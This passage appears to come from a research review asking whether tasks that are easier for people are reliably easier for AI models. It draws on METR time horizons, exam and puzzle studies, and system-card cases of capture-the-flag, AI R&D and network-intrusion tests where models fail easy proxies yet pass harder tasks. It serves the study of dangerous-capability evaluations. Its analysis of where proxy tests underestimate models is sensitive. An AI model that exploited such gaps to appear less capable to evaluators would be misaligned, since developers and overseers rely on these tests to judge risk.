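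Word puzzles show more disagreement in both directions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared 39 setups of seven models with 10,000 players per puzzle on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players list all the words they can make from seven letters. On the whole, models missed the same words that players missed. But 91% of players found "data", while about 94% of the model setups missed it, and the results for "papa" and "ammo" were similar. Most of the setups used small Qwen models, but those models can't fully explain the result. Even if every Qwen setup missed "data" every time, the Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini setups must have missed it more than 70% of the time to produce that average.

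The reverse happened with some Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026). Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

People and models agreed moderately well in two further comparisons. *RIDE* (2025) compares the results of 35 models on 2,000 math problems with the difficulty levels people had assigned. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models across 19 combinations of text task and language.

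| Tasks | Correlation between human and model difficulty |
|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 0.13 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 |
| Cambridge English reading test | 0.31 |
| Math problems | 0.34 |
| SAT math | 0.39 |
| Spelling Bee words | 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model |
| 19 combinations of text task and language | 0.52 |
| 19 categories in *Humanity's First Exam* | −0.64 |

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, studied a different sort of task, grading children's short written answers. He combined 890 published results on ten exam questions and measured human difficulty by how often trained graders disagreed with one another. That disagreement had no detectable effect on how well models matched the human grades, and some of the questions that people graded most consistently were the hardest for models. With only ten questions, however, the estimate is too uncertain to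 rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Even the positive correlations in the table are too weak to establish the order of two particular tasks. For the math problems, *RIDE* also gives a correlation of 0.25 based on comparing problems in pairs. If we ignore ties, about 38% of pairs were in the opposite order for models and people. The share would be lower for pairs that are far apart in human difficulty, which is one reason for a developer to want a large margin of safety.

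### What a model expects people to find hard

Asking a model which proxies are harder measures its judgment of difficulty, which is different from how difficult the proxies are for the model itself. Researchers have studied the two separately.

Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its answer and asked them to predict how hard students would find it. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer and generally stronger GPT-5 scored 0.34. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own failures track human difficulty even less well than their predictions do. Their averages don't really support this, because the correlation between the models' failures and human difficulty also averages about 0.28.

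In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Zhou and Xu (2026) also had models predict how difficult students would find reading and writing questions. All the models had trouble identifying the hard ones, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

Models are also poor at predicting which questions they will get wrong. Li and colleagues compared pairs of questions where a model had answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. On average, the models had rated the question they failed as harder only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model's difficulty ratings are therefore weak evidence of what students find hard, and even weaker evidence of what the model itself finds hard.

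### Moravec's paradox

Many researchers who find that models struggle with tasks people find easy cite the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over a billion years, whereas abstract thought is recent and only seems difficult because we are bad at it.

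*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, distinguishes Moravec's original claim from the popular version. The original claim was roughly that reasoning takes little computing power and perception takes a lot. The popular version is that whatever is hard for humans is easy for computers, and the other way round. If the popular version were true, the inability argument would not work, because a model's failure on a proxy that is easy for humans would suggest that it could do a harmful step that is hard for them.

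Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a more careful version of the evolutionary explanation. He argues that evolution cannot have specified each connection in the brain, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections, by his estimate, hold around 100 terabytes. Evolution must have shaped the brain's general layout and its way of learning instead. It would have improved these most for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival, such as seeing and moving. Erdil estimates that leading AI systems already had at least as much computing power as a brain and far more training data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for the tasks people still do better. He therefore expects AI to catch up earliest on tasks that evolution did little to optimize, and on those where a model can train on far more examples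 than a person meets in a lifetime.

Erdil also has an explanation for why people misjudge difficulty. Seeing and walking seem easy because nearly everyone does them well, while mathematics seems hard because people's ability varies enormously. If this is right, the share of people who succeed at a task is a misleading measure of its difficulty for AI, particularly when the task involves perception. Erdil admits that his account is speculative. He still thinks human and AI difficulty are related, because brains and artificial neural networks work in similar ways, but that the correlation is hidden because natural selection improved some human abilities more than others.

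He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics before work that demands good perception and dexterity, and so far his forecast has held up fairly well. Kelly and colleagues introduce their exam by contrasting elementary mistakes with recent achievements such as a formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the pattern come from the choice of tasks?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A proper test would require sampling from all tasks, including the many that are easy for both people and computers (such as measuring how bright an image is) and the many that are hard for both (such as predicting stock prices). AI researchers find these tasks boring or hopeless, so they focus on the ones where people and computers differ. Among those, tasks that are hard for people are bound to look easy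 for computers, and vice versa.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and AI, 400 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people, and 100 are hard only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is then 0.6. If researchers study all 200 tasks that are hard for only one of them, but just a tenth of the others, the correlation in their sample is about −0.43.

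The evidence above supports Narayanan on the overall pattern. When researchers took questions from existing exams, puzzles and tests, the correlations were positive. The only clearly negative correlation comes from Kelly and colleagues, who looked for tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) describes a hearing test built by the same kind of selection. Its designers set out to collect sounds that people understand and AI systems do not, then likened the resulting gap to the paradox.

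His objection does not explain away the disagreements. Nobody picked the Spelling Bee words because models would miss them, but "data" was easy for people and hard for nearly every model setup. Many questions on the medical exam were hard for students and easy for models.

Developers also select their tasks, because an inability argument needs proxies that the model fails and that people consider easier than the real thing. A developer looking for such proxies is searching among much the same kinds of tasks as those in *Humanity's First Exam*, and is likely to find ones that are unusually hard for models. The reassuring correlations from ordinary exams may not apply to proxies selected this way.

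Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation as well. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that one can learn without common sense, and that computers have reasoned well only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. He also says that people no longer cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, because it improved so much after 2012, but *KidVis* (2026), which appeared the same month as his essay, tests models on ten kinds of child-level visual task and presents the results as confirming the paradox for vision.

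### Why the order differs

The evidence is strongest for a difference between perceiving things and handling symbols. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge classify the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception, and a second judge from another company attributed 72%. Since 58% of the questions included a picture, perception is moderately overrepresented among the errors. The effect of longer reasoning is stronger evidence. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of math sets that met the strict standard rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while the share of vision sets rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Longer reasoning apparently does little for a model that has misread the picture, though it can catch calculation errors.

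Other visual tests show similar weaknesses. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), people scored 95.4% on simple perception problems and the best model listed scored 68.7%. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 intuitive visual tasks. Its score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the images, so the questions do depend on them. The gap between people and models varies with the type of input, though. *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026) combines the sight of strokes with the scratching sound they make. People scored far lower with sound alone than with any other form of input. Models scored below 10% with every form, but often did best with sound.

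How often something appears in the training data probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that models did worse on geography questions about less popular cities, although people find those harder as well. Kelly and colleagues report clearer evidence. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A person who has never seen the original puzzle cannot make that mistake.

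Frequency has to mean more than how common a word is, since "data" must appear constantly in training text. Tuck and Verma hypothesize, but have not tested, that models avoid improbable-looking letter patterns, such as doubled consonants and repeated syllables, when nothing in the context points to the word. Unusual phrasing does not seem to explain why models find trick questions hard. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.06 between how natural such questions sound and how hard they are for 12 models, although the questions all sounded fairly natural, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

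There is only weak evidence for the popular explanation that tokenization causes models' spelling mistakes. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so their input does not directly show how a word is spelled. Tuck and Verma tested whether Qwen models were more likely to miss words with more tokens, and found that the number of tokens made no difference once they accounted for the number of letters. This is evidence against tokenization as the reason some words are harder than others. However, every model they tested used tokens, so a model that processed single letters might still find all of the words easier.

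Hardy found some evidence that models with a larger token vocabulary grade children's answers better, though the benefit tapers off. He suspects that small vocabularies break children's phonetic spellings into odd fragments, and that very large ones include tokens the model has rarely seen. But the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero in his most careful analysis, and he warns that vocabulary size is hard to separate from other differences between model families.

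Narayanan suggests that models may also be better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can then train them on huge numbers of attempts with immediate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from the result of each one, but no program can sort a million legal arguments into good and bad. This explanation fits the models' strength in mathematics, but it is incomplete. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, including the counting questions that are hard for models, have short answers that are easy to check.

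What developers choose to measure may matter as much as what they can check. Vendrow and colleagues describe researchers creating benchmarks that models mostly fail, then retiring them once scores level off at around 90% to 95%. After that, developers have little incentive to fix the remaining errors on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues similarly suspected that the developers of GPT-4 and its contemporaries wanted higher benchmark scores and could get them by having models solve more hard questions while still failing easy ones.

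### Why the order changes from one model to the next

Most of these causes depend on developers' choices, so they can change with each new model. Computer vision is the classic example. Narayanan points out that the main scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, and that progress came suddenly around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. Anyone who used Moravec's observation to predict that recognizing objects would stay hard would have been wrong.

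Much smaller changes can also alter the order. The table shows the share of question sets in *Humanity's First Exam* for which a model answered all four versions correctly in all four attempts at each.

| Model and reasoning effort | Math and algorithmic | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
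| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, low | 57.2% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 84.3% |

Scores on spatial and vision questions both more than doubled from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, while scores on reasoning and language barely changed. A developer using spatial tasks as proxies would have seen 5.1 fail most of them and 5.2 pass most of them, and the reasoning scores would have been little help in predicting the change. Vision is no longer the weakest category for GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model. It scores 90.2% on vision and 88.9% on reasoning and language, though this difference means little because there were only 18 sets of reasoning questions.

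The two rows for GPT-6.2 Sol are more surprising because they describe the same model. At the highest effort, it does best on math and worst on vision, as models generally did in the comparison with people. At low effort, it does best on vision and worst on math, the order Kelly and colleagues found for people. Whether this model reverses the human order therefore depends on a setting the user can change.

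Reasoning models have also caught up on tasks where humans once seemed clearly better. *ConceptARC* is a set of visual puzzles designed to be fairly easy for people. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 scored much higher on it than models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o.

The order of difficulty can also differ between models of the same period. Among the 12 models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, the five pairs with the least similar failures all include Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that takes the order from other companies' models, or from its own previous model, is making an assumption much like the assumption that tasks hard for people are hard for models. Whichever model it measures, the developer would need to use at least as much reasoning effort as an attacker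 could, because the order may differ at low effort.

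## How well does human difficulty predict what a model can do?

Exam questions that are harder for people tend to be harder for models, but the correlation is too weak to predict which of two questions a model is more likely to get wrong. The correlation looks much stronger across practical tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which times people on a task and then measures how often models complete it.

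### Human time as a measure of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes people three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest tasks take a day or more. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and a task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, researchers estimated the time.

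Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are estimated for each model. The formula resembles Rasch's, but it uses the logarithm of t instead of a difficulty estimated from the results. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate.

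Human time predicted the models' average success rate well, explaining about 80% of the variation between tasks (an R² of about 0.8). By comparison, the strongest positive correlation among the exams, puzzles and text tasks discussed earlier was 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation.

In these results, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. So when the time a task takes people grows about fivefold, a model's success rate falls from 80% to 50%, a drop of about 1.4 logits. At that rate, the two-logit gap in the earlier example of the 20 proxies corresponds to a harmful step that takes people roughly ten times as long as its proxy.

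Horizons have grown quickly, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. But the suite has few tasks that long, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. That uncertainty in the horizons is a problem for the inability argument, which depends on what one model can do now.

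METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. The assumption was close to correct over most of the range of task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. A step that takes people half an hour may therefore be no harder for a model than a proxy that takes them three minutes.

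One possible reason is that the time people take on short tasks partly depends on how fast they read. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Expertise as a measure of difficulty

Another way to rank tasks is by the experience a person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, sorts cybersecurity tasks into four levels, from novice to expert. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By the time of the report, the best models completed 50% on average. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, and no model the Institute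 tested completed one until 2025.

A similar order appears within one simulated attack. The Institute built a practice network with nine flags to capture and tested models on the first three separately. Models increasingly captured the easiest of these, but success rates on the other two stayed low.

These results support the ordering assumption for groups of tasks, but less so for single tasks. The best models still failed half their attempts at apprentice-level tasks when at least one model could already do some expert-level work, so a developer who used one apprentice-level task as a proxy might easily have seen a capable model fail it.

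Comparing two versions of the same task gives firmer evidence about which is harder. The UK AI Security Institute tests the design of plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, in two versions. In the easy version, the model receives the database keys for the sequences it must retrieve. In the hard version, it has to work out which fragments of a virus it needs and how to find them. The hard version includes nearly all of the work in the easy one, so a model that cannot do the easy version is very unlikely to manage the hard one. This only ranks the two tests, so a developer would still have to show that the real harmful step is at least as hard as the easy version.

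### When tasks take people equally long

Tasks that take humans the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for models. METR's suite includes five public machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours of human work. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time on one, half the time on another, a quarter of the time on two more, and never on the fifth. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded on that fifth task every time.

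In repeated attempts at a particular task, too, models often succeed every time or fail every time, for reasons that the time a task takes humans does not capture. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if human time fully determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

Kwa and colleagues also gave three models from 2024 some real jobs from one of METR's own code repositories. The table shows three of these jobs, each of which took the code's maintainers about five minutes. Each score is an average over 5 to 12 attempts, on a scale from 0 (unusable) to 1 (ready to use).

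| Job | Maintainer's time | Outside contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Issue 11 was the simplest for maintainers, since it only required adding simple comments to ten files, but no model completed it. GPT-4o did better on Issue 1 than on Issue 9, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. Current models would probably do much better on all three, but the example shows that tasks taking people the same time can differ in difficulty for models.

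The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. A developer therefore has to decide whose time to use before saying that a proxy is easier than a harmful step. The same problem arises with capture-the-flag contests, where organizers can record how long the first team took to solve each challenge. A typical professional may need much longer.

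Some of the variation is related to how messy the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

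This is somewhat reassuring, because a real attack is probably messier than a practice task, and so harder for a model than the time it takes a human would suggest. But messiness explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation, and Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the messiness features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so a developer should not expect messiness to hold models back for long.

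*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest results, extends the suite to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If work that needs judgment is unusually hard for models, it makes a poor proxy for a harmful step that mostly involves coding.

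The good fit between human time and model success may not extend far beyond software. Nguyen and Fithian cite an attempt by METR to repeat its analysis on video understanding, which found only a weak relationship, and a study of a broad range of paid work with a similar result. Most of METR's original tasks involved only text, because models were relatively good at text. They therefore include few of the visual tasks, where difficulty differs most between people and models.

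### Do models differ mainly in one general ability?

A failed proxy would be more informative if models differed mainly in a single general ability, because the failure would then be evidence about every other task. Some evidence suggests they do. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Nguyen and Fithian described each model by a single ability number, and after rescaling, these numbers matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996).

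Both results probably overstate how alike models are on tasks of similar difficulty. Nearly every recent model can pick out a shell script, and few could do a day's research when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so two models could have similar results overall while differing on many tasks of medium difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that a single number could describe a model's ability, and did not test this against alternatives. They had to add a separate term for repeated attempts, because a model's ability and a task's difficulty did not fully describe its results on that task.

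Even if models had a single general ability, tasks could have the same order of difficulty for all models but a different order for people. *BRIDGE* (2026) therefore first estimates task difficulty from models' results and then calibrates that scale to human completion times.

To test whether models internally represent how difficult problems are for humans, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, recorded the internal activations of 60 models as the models read math and programming problems. They then trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict each problem's difficulty from those activations. For competition math problems, whose difficulty ratings were based on human results, the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.81 for competitive programming and only 0.58 for school math problems, whose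 ratings were based on other language models' results.

They then trained a small math model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. As the model's accuracy improved, human difficulty became easier to read from its activations, while difficulty based on other models became harder to read.

This is weaker support for the ordering assumption than it might seem. A probe can predict human difficulty if the activations reflect a problem's topic or wording, even if the problem is not hard for the model. The comparison also uses different problems for the two kinds of difficulty, which may explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.58. When Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the small model's activations in the "easy" direction, it solved more problems, largely because it stopped repeating itself endlessly. This shows that the information can affect behavior, but not that the same problems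 are hard for the model and for people.

### From a good average to a single pair

A scale can fit well on average and still put many pairs of tasks in the wrong order. Suppose that human times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that human time explains 80% of the variation in difficulty for models. If the remaining variation is normally distributed and equally wide for short and long tasks, about 15% of randomly chosen pairs would be in the opposite order for models. Pairs with similar human times are more likely to be reversed.

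| How long the harmful step takes people, compared with the proxy | Chance that the step is easier for models |
|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 38% |
| 5 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 16% |
| 30 times | 7% |
| 100 times | 2.5% |

The average fit looks good because the tasks range so widely in length that most pairs are far apart, and it is easy to predict that models will find a day's work harder than a three-second question. If the tasks covered half that range on the logarithmic scale, with the same scatter, human time would explain only 50% of the variation, and models would find the longer task easier in a quarter of all pairs. A developer's proxies and harmful steps probably cover a narrower range than METR's suite, since few evaluators would use a three-second question to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack.

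Errors in the human times contribute to the scatter, but they are probably not the main cause. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and averaging several timings reduces the error.

An inability argument usually depends on only a few of these pairs, because a threat model has a limited number of steps and the developer may have only one or two proxies for each. If the order is wrong for the step that an attacker needs, reversals on other tasks do not compensate for that error.

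Using more proxies helps less than it would if reversals were independent, because a step that happens to be unusually easy for models can be easier than all of its proxies at once. In the example above, suppose a developer has three proxies, each of which takes people a tenth as long as the harmful step. The chance that all three are harder for models than the step is about 3.6%, compared with 0.4% if the reversals were independent.

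Attackers can also choose between methods. Suppose any one of five steps would serve an attacker's purpose, and each takes people ten times as long as the same proxy task. The chance that at least one step is easier for models than the proxy is about 42%, compared with 16% if there is only one step. Real alternatives may be similar to one another, which would lower the 42% figure, but a developer who has considered only one of them is likely to underestimate the risk.

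It also matters how surprising the failure is. METR notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. If a model with a 12-hour horizon consistently fails a proxy that takes people ten minutes, the most likely explanation is that this proxy is unusually hard for the model. The model would still have a better than even chance of completing a typical software task that takes people two hours, according to METR's curve.

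## Can a model fail an easy proxy and still do the harder real step?

In the worked example on human time, a step that takes people ten times as long as its proxy was still easier for models in about one case in six. If that figure is roughly right, developers' own test results should contain ordering violations, in which a model fails the easier of two tasks and succeeds at the harder one. Those results do contain violations, but the clearest ones involve two practice tasks. There appears to be no published case in which a model failed an easy proxy and then carried out a catastrophic step.

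### What counts as a genuine case

It is easy to set a model's silly mistake beside an impressive achievement and conclude that its order of difficulty is upside down. But such pairs often involve different models, or the same model with very different help. A genuine ordering violation has to meet five conditions:

1. The same model attempts both tasks.
2. The elicitation is comparable, including the tools, the number of attempts and the help from people.
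3. Someone presented the proxy as the easier task before the results came in.
4. The model fails the proxy reliably, and fails because it lacks the ability.
5. Someone has documented its success at the harder step.

The failure on the proxy and the success on the real step must come from the same version of a model, because versions that share a product name can perform differently. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tested two versions on a small simulated network. Without hints, the main version, gpt-5-thinking, failed all 30 attempts to break in, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded twice. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the main version tended to stop sooner.

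The proxy and the real step need comparable elicitation, because a poor setup can make an easy task look impossible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer who relied on the 5% figure would have been falsely reassured because of weak elicitation, not because the proxy was harder than the real step.

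A model can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 sets of five similar proteins and asked which ones bind to a target. Exactly one in each set did, but the model did not know how many to look for. It scored 0.4% even with four attempts at each problem, and OpenAI concluded that it had minimal ability to tell the proteins apart. But picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, and at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, so being unable to tell the proteins apart cannot by itself explain the score. The model probably named several proteins, or none, in nearly every answer.

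The table applies the five conditions to some of the best-documented candidates.

| Case | Same model? | Comparable elicitation? | Proxy presented as easier? | Reliable failure? | Success at the harder task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard cybersecurity challenges, Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice challenges |
| Bug fixes and AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, in test tasks |
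| Simulated network and a flaw in Linux, o3 | Yes | No | Not directly | Yes | Yes, in real software |
| Lab-protocol questions and virology questions, GPT-5 | Yes | Roughly | No | No | Yes, in test questions |
| Lab-protocol questions and a cloning method, GPT-5 | Probably | No | No | No | Yes, in a harmless experiment |

Of the five cases, only the cybersecurity challenges meet all five conditions, and their harder task is also a practice exercise. The other four cases only suggest a reversal. None of the cases involves a catastrophic step, but this is weak reassurance because a reversal at such a step might be discovered only through a real attack.

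### Cybersecurity challenges in the wrong order

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports results for 58 capture-the-flag challenges. Each was rated for difficulty using a scoring system from Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs. The rating reflects the complexity of the code, the difficulty of finding and exploiting the flaw, and the expertise required. It also corresponds roughly to the time one person would need. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts.

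| Rating | Time for one person | Solved by Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 1.5 hours | 23 of 29 |
| Medium | 1.5 to 4 hours | 5 of 15 |
| Hard | Well over 4 hours | 3 of 14 |

The challenges are in the expected order of difficulty as groups, but many individual ones are not. In cryptography, Opus 4 failed three of the seven easy challenges but solved two of the nine hard ones. In reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, it failed two of the five easy challenges and both medium ones, yet solved the only hard one.

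Pairing every easy challenge with every hard one gives an estimate of how common such reversals are. Opus 4 solved only one challenge in 271 of these pairs, and in 18 of those (about 7%) it solved the hard one. When medium challenges are paired with hard ones, the share rises to 30 of 85 (35%). This fits the earlier finding that reversals are most likely between tasks of similar difficulty for humans.

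These results meet the test well because the model, the tools and the number of attempts were the same throughout, and the ratings did not depend on how this model performed. However, a single success in 30 attempts counts as solving a challenge, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts succeeded, so some of the results could be luck. If the model had a 3% chance per attempt on both an easy and a hard challenge, it would solve the hard one but not the easy one about 24% of the time. Even then, the two challenges would be equally hard for the model, which also contradicts the ratings.

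Some easy challenges may also have been faulty. Anthropic describes a set of 22 cryptography challenges, but in its charts for the later Claude Opus 4.5 it counts results out of 18 and doesn't explain the difference. If it left out broken challenges, those may have caused some of Opus 4's failures.

A developer whose only proxy was one of the easy challenges that Opus 4 failed would have wrongly concluded that the model could not solve any of the hard ones. Anthropic looked at the whole set, which makes that mistake much less likely.

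### Bug fixes and AI research

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability are a larger-scale example. Until early 2026, the company tested its models against a series of thresholds. The first, a checkpoint, was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The next, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

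For the checkpoint, Anthropic used the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from Python projects. These were the problems that should take an engineer more than an hour, and a model had to solve more than half of them on average over ten trials. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic built a suite of machine-learning tasks. In its system cards, including the one for Opus 4, it described these tasks as "harder to solve than the previous problems", meaning the bug fixes. Opus 4 scored below the required score on the bug fixes and on most of the research tasks.

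In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 still fell short on the bug fixes, but Anthropic reported that the model now crossed the thresholds on most of the harder tasks.

| Task | Estimated human time | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix hard bugs | Over 1 hour each | More than 50% | 47% (21 of 45) |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 4 hours | Score of 12 | 19.5 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 to 8 hours | 4 times as fast | 16.5 times |
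| Speed up low-level code | Between 1 and 8 hours | 100 times as fast | 252 times |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 40 hours | 90% of complex tests | 69% |

Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. Anthropic reports that it fixed an average of 21.24 out of 45 bugs, and it needed more than 22.5. Yet it made the low-level code 427 times as fast with an experimental setup, and at best 190 times as fast with the standard one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a speedup of 300 times.

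This case doesn't meet the test because the models did not reliably fail the easier task. A model that fixes 47% of hard bugs can fix hard bugs, and it missed the threshold by one or two problems. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 45%, there would be no reversal. The result depends as much on where a developer sets its thresholds as on what is hard for models.

Anthropic also scored the tasks differently, averaging the bug-fix results over ten trials but often reporting the best of many runs on the research tasks. This explains only part of the reversal, because Opus 4.5's average speedup on the low-level code and its median score on the robot task were also above the threshold.

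A likelier explanation is that the research tasks let the model measure its own progress. It can run the code, measure its speed, and keep trying. With a bug fix, the model has to infer what the maintainers wanted, and success depends on hidden tests. If this explanation is right, bug fixes are a poor proxy for any step where an attacker's model can measure how close it is to success.

Anthropic's two tests of the checkpoint had already given opposite results for Opus 4. The model fell short on the bug fixes but passed a METR task that involves removing near-duplicate lines from a large file. Opus 4 needed to succeed in 20% of trials on that task and succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%.

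Crossing the harder thresholds did not mean the models could do the real job. None of the 18 staff Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level researcher. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 at first said this was already possible or likely within three months. When Anthropic contacted the five, they had either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic describes the automated tasks as short pieces of a junior researcher's work, which makes them proxies too. The reversal is therefore between two sets of proxies, and is little evidence of whether either set is easier or harder than the real step.

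A developer that had tested only the bug fixes would still have been misled about the research tasks. Anthropic ran both, and for Opus 4.6 it no longer relied on automated tests to rule out AI R&D-4.

### A simulated network and a flaw in Linux

The case closest to a real harmful step involves o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes tests on two simulated networks. One imitates a small online retailer, and the other, which OpenAI designed to be easier, has only two machines. The model had to work out for itself how to get from an initial foothold to protected information.

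o3 did not succeed on either network. It failed in 30 attempts at the retailer and 16 at the smaller network, and failed again when OpenAI gave it a rough plan. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the code for the attack. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not pose a high risk of carrying out cyber operations on its own. Irregular, which ran separate tests, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges and none of the four hard ones, and judged that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

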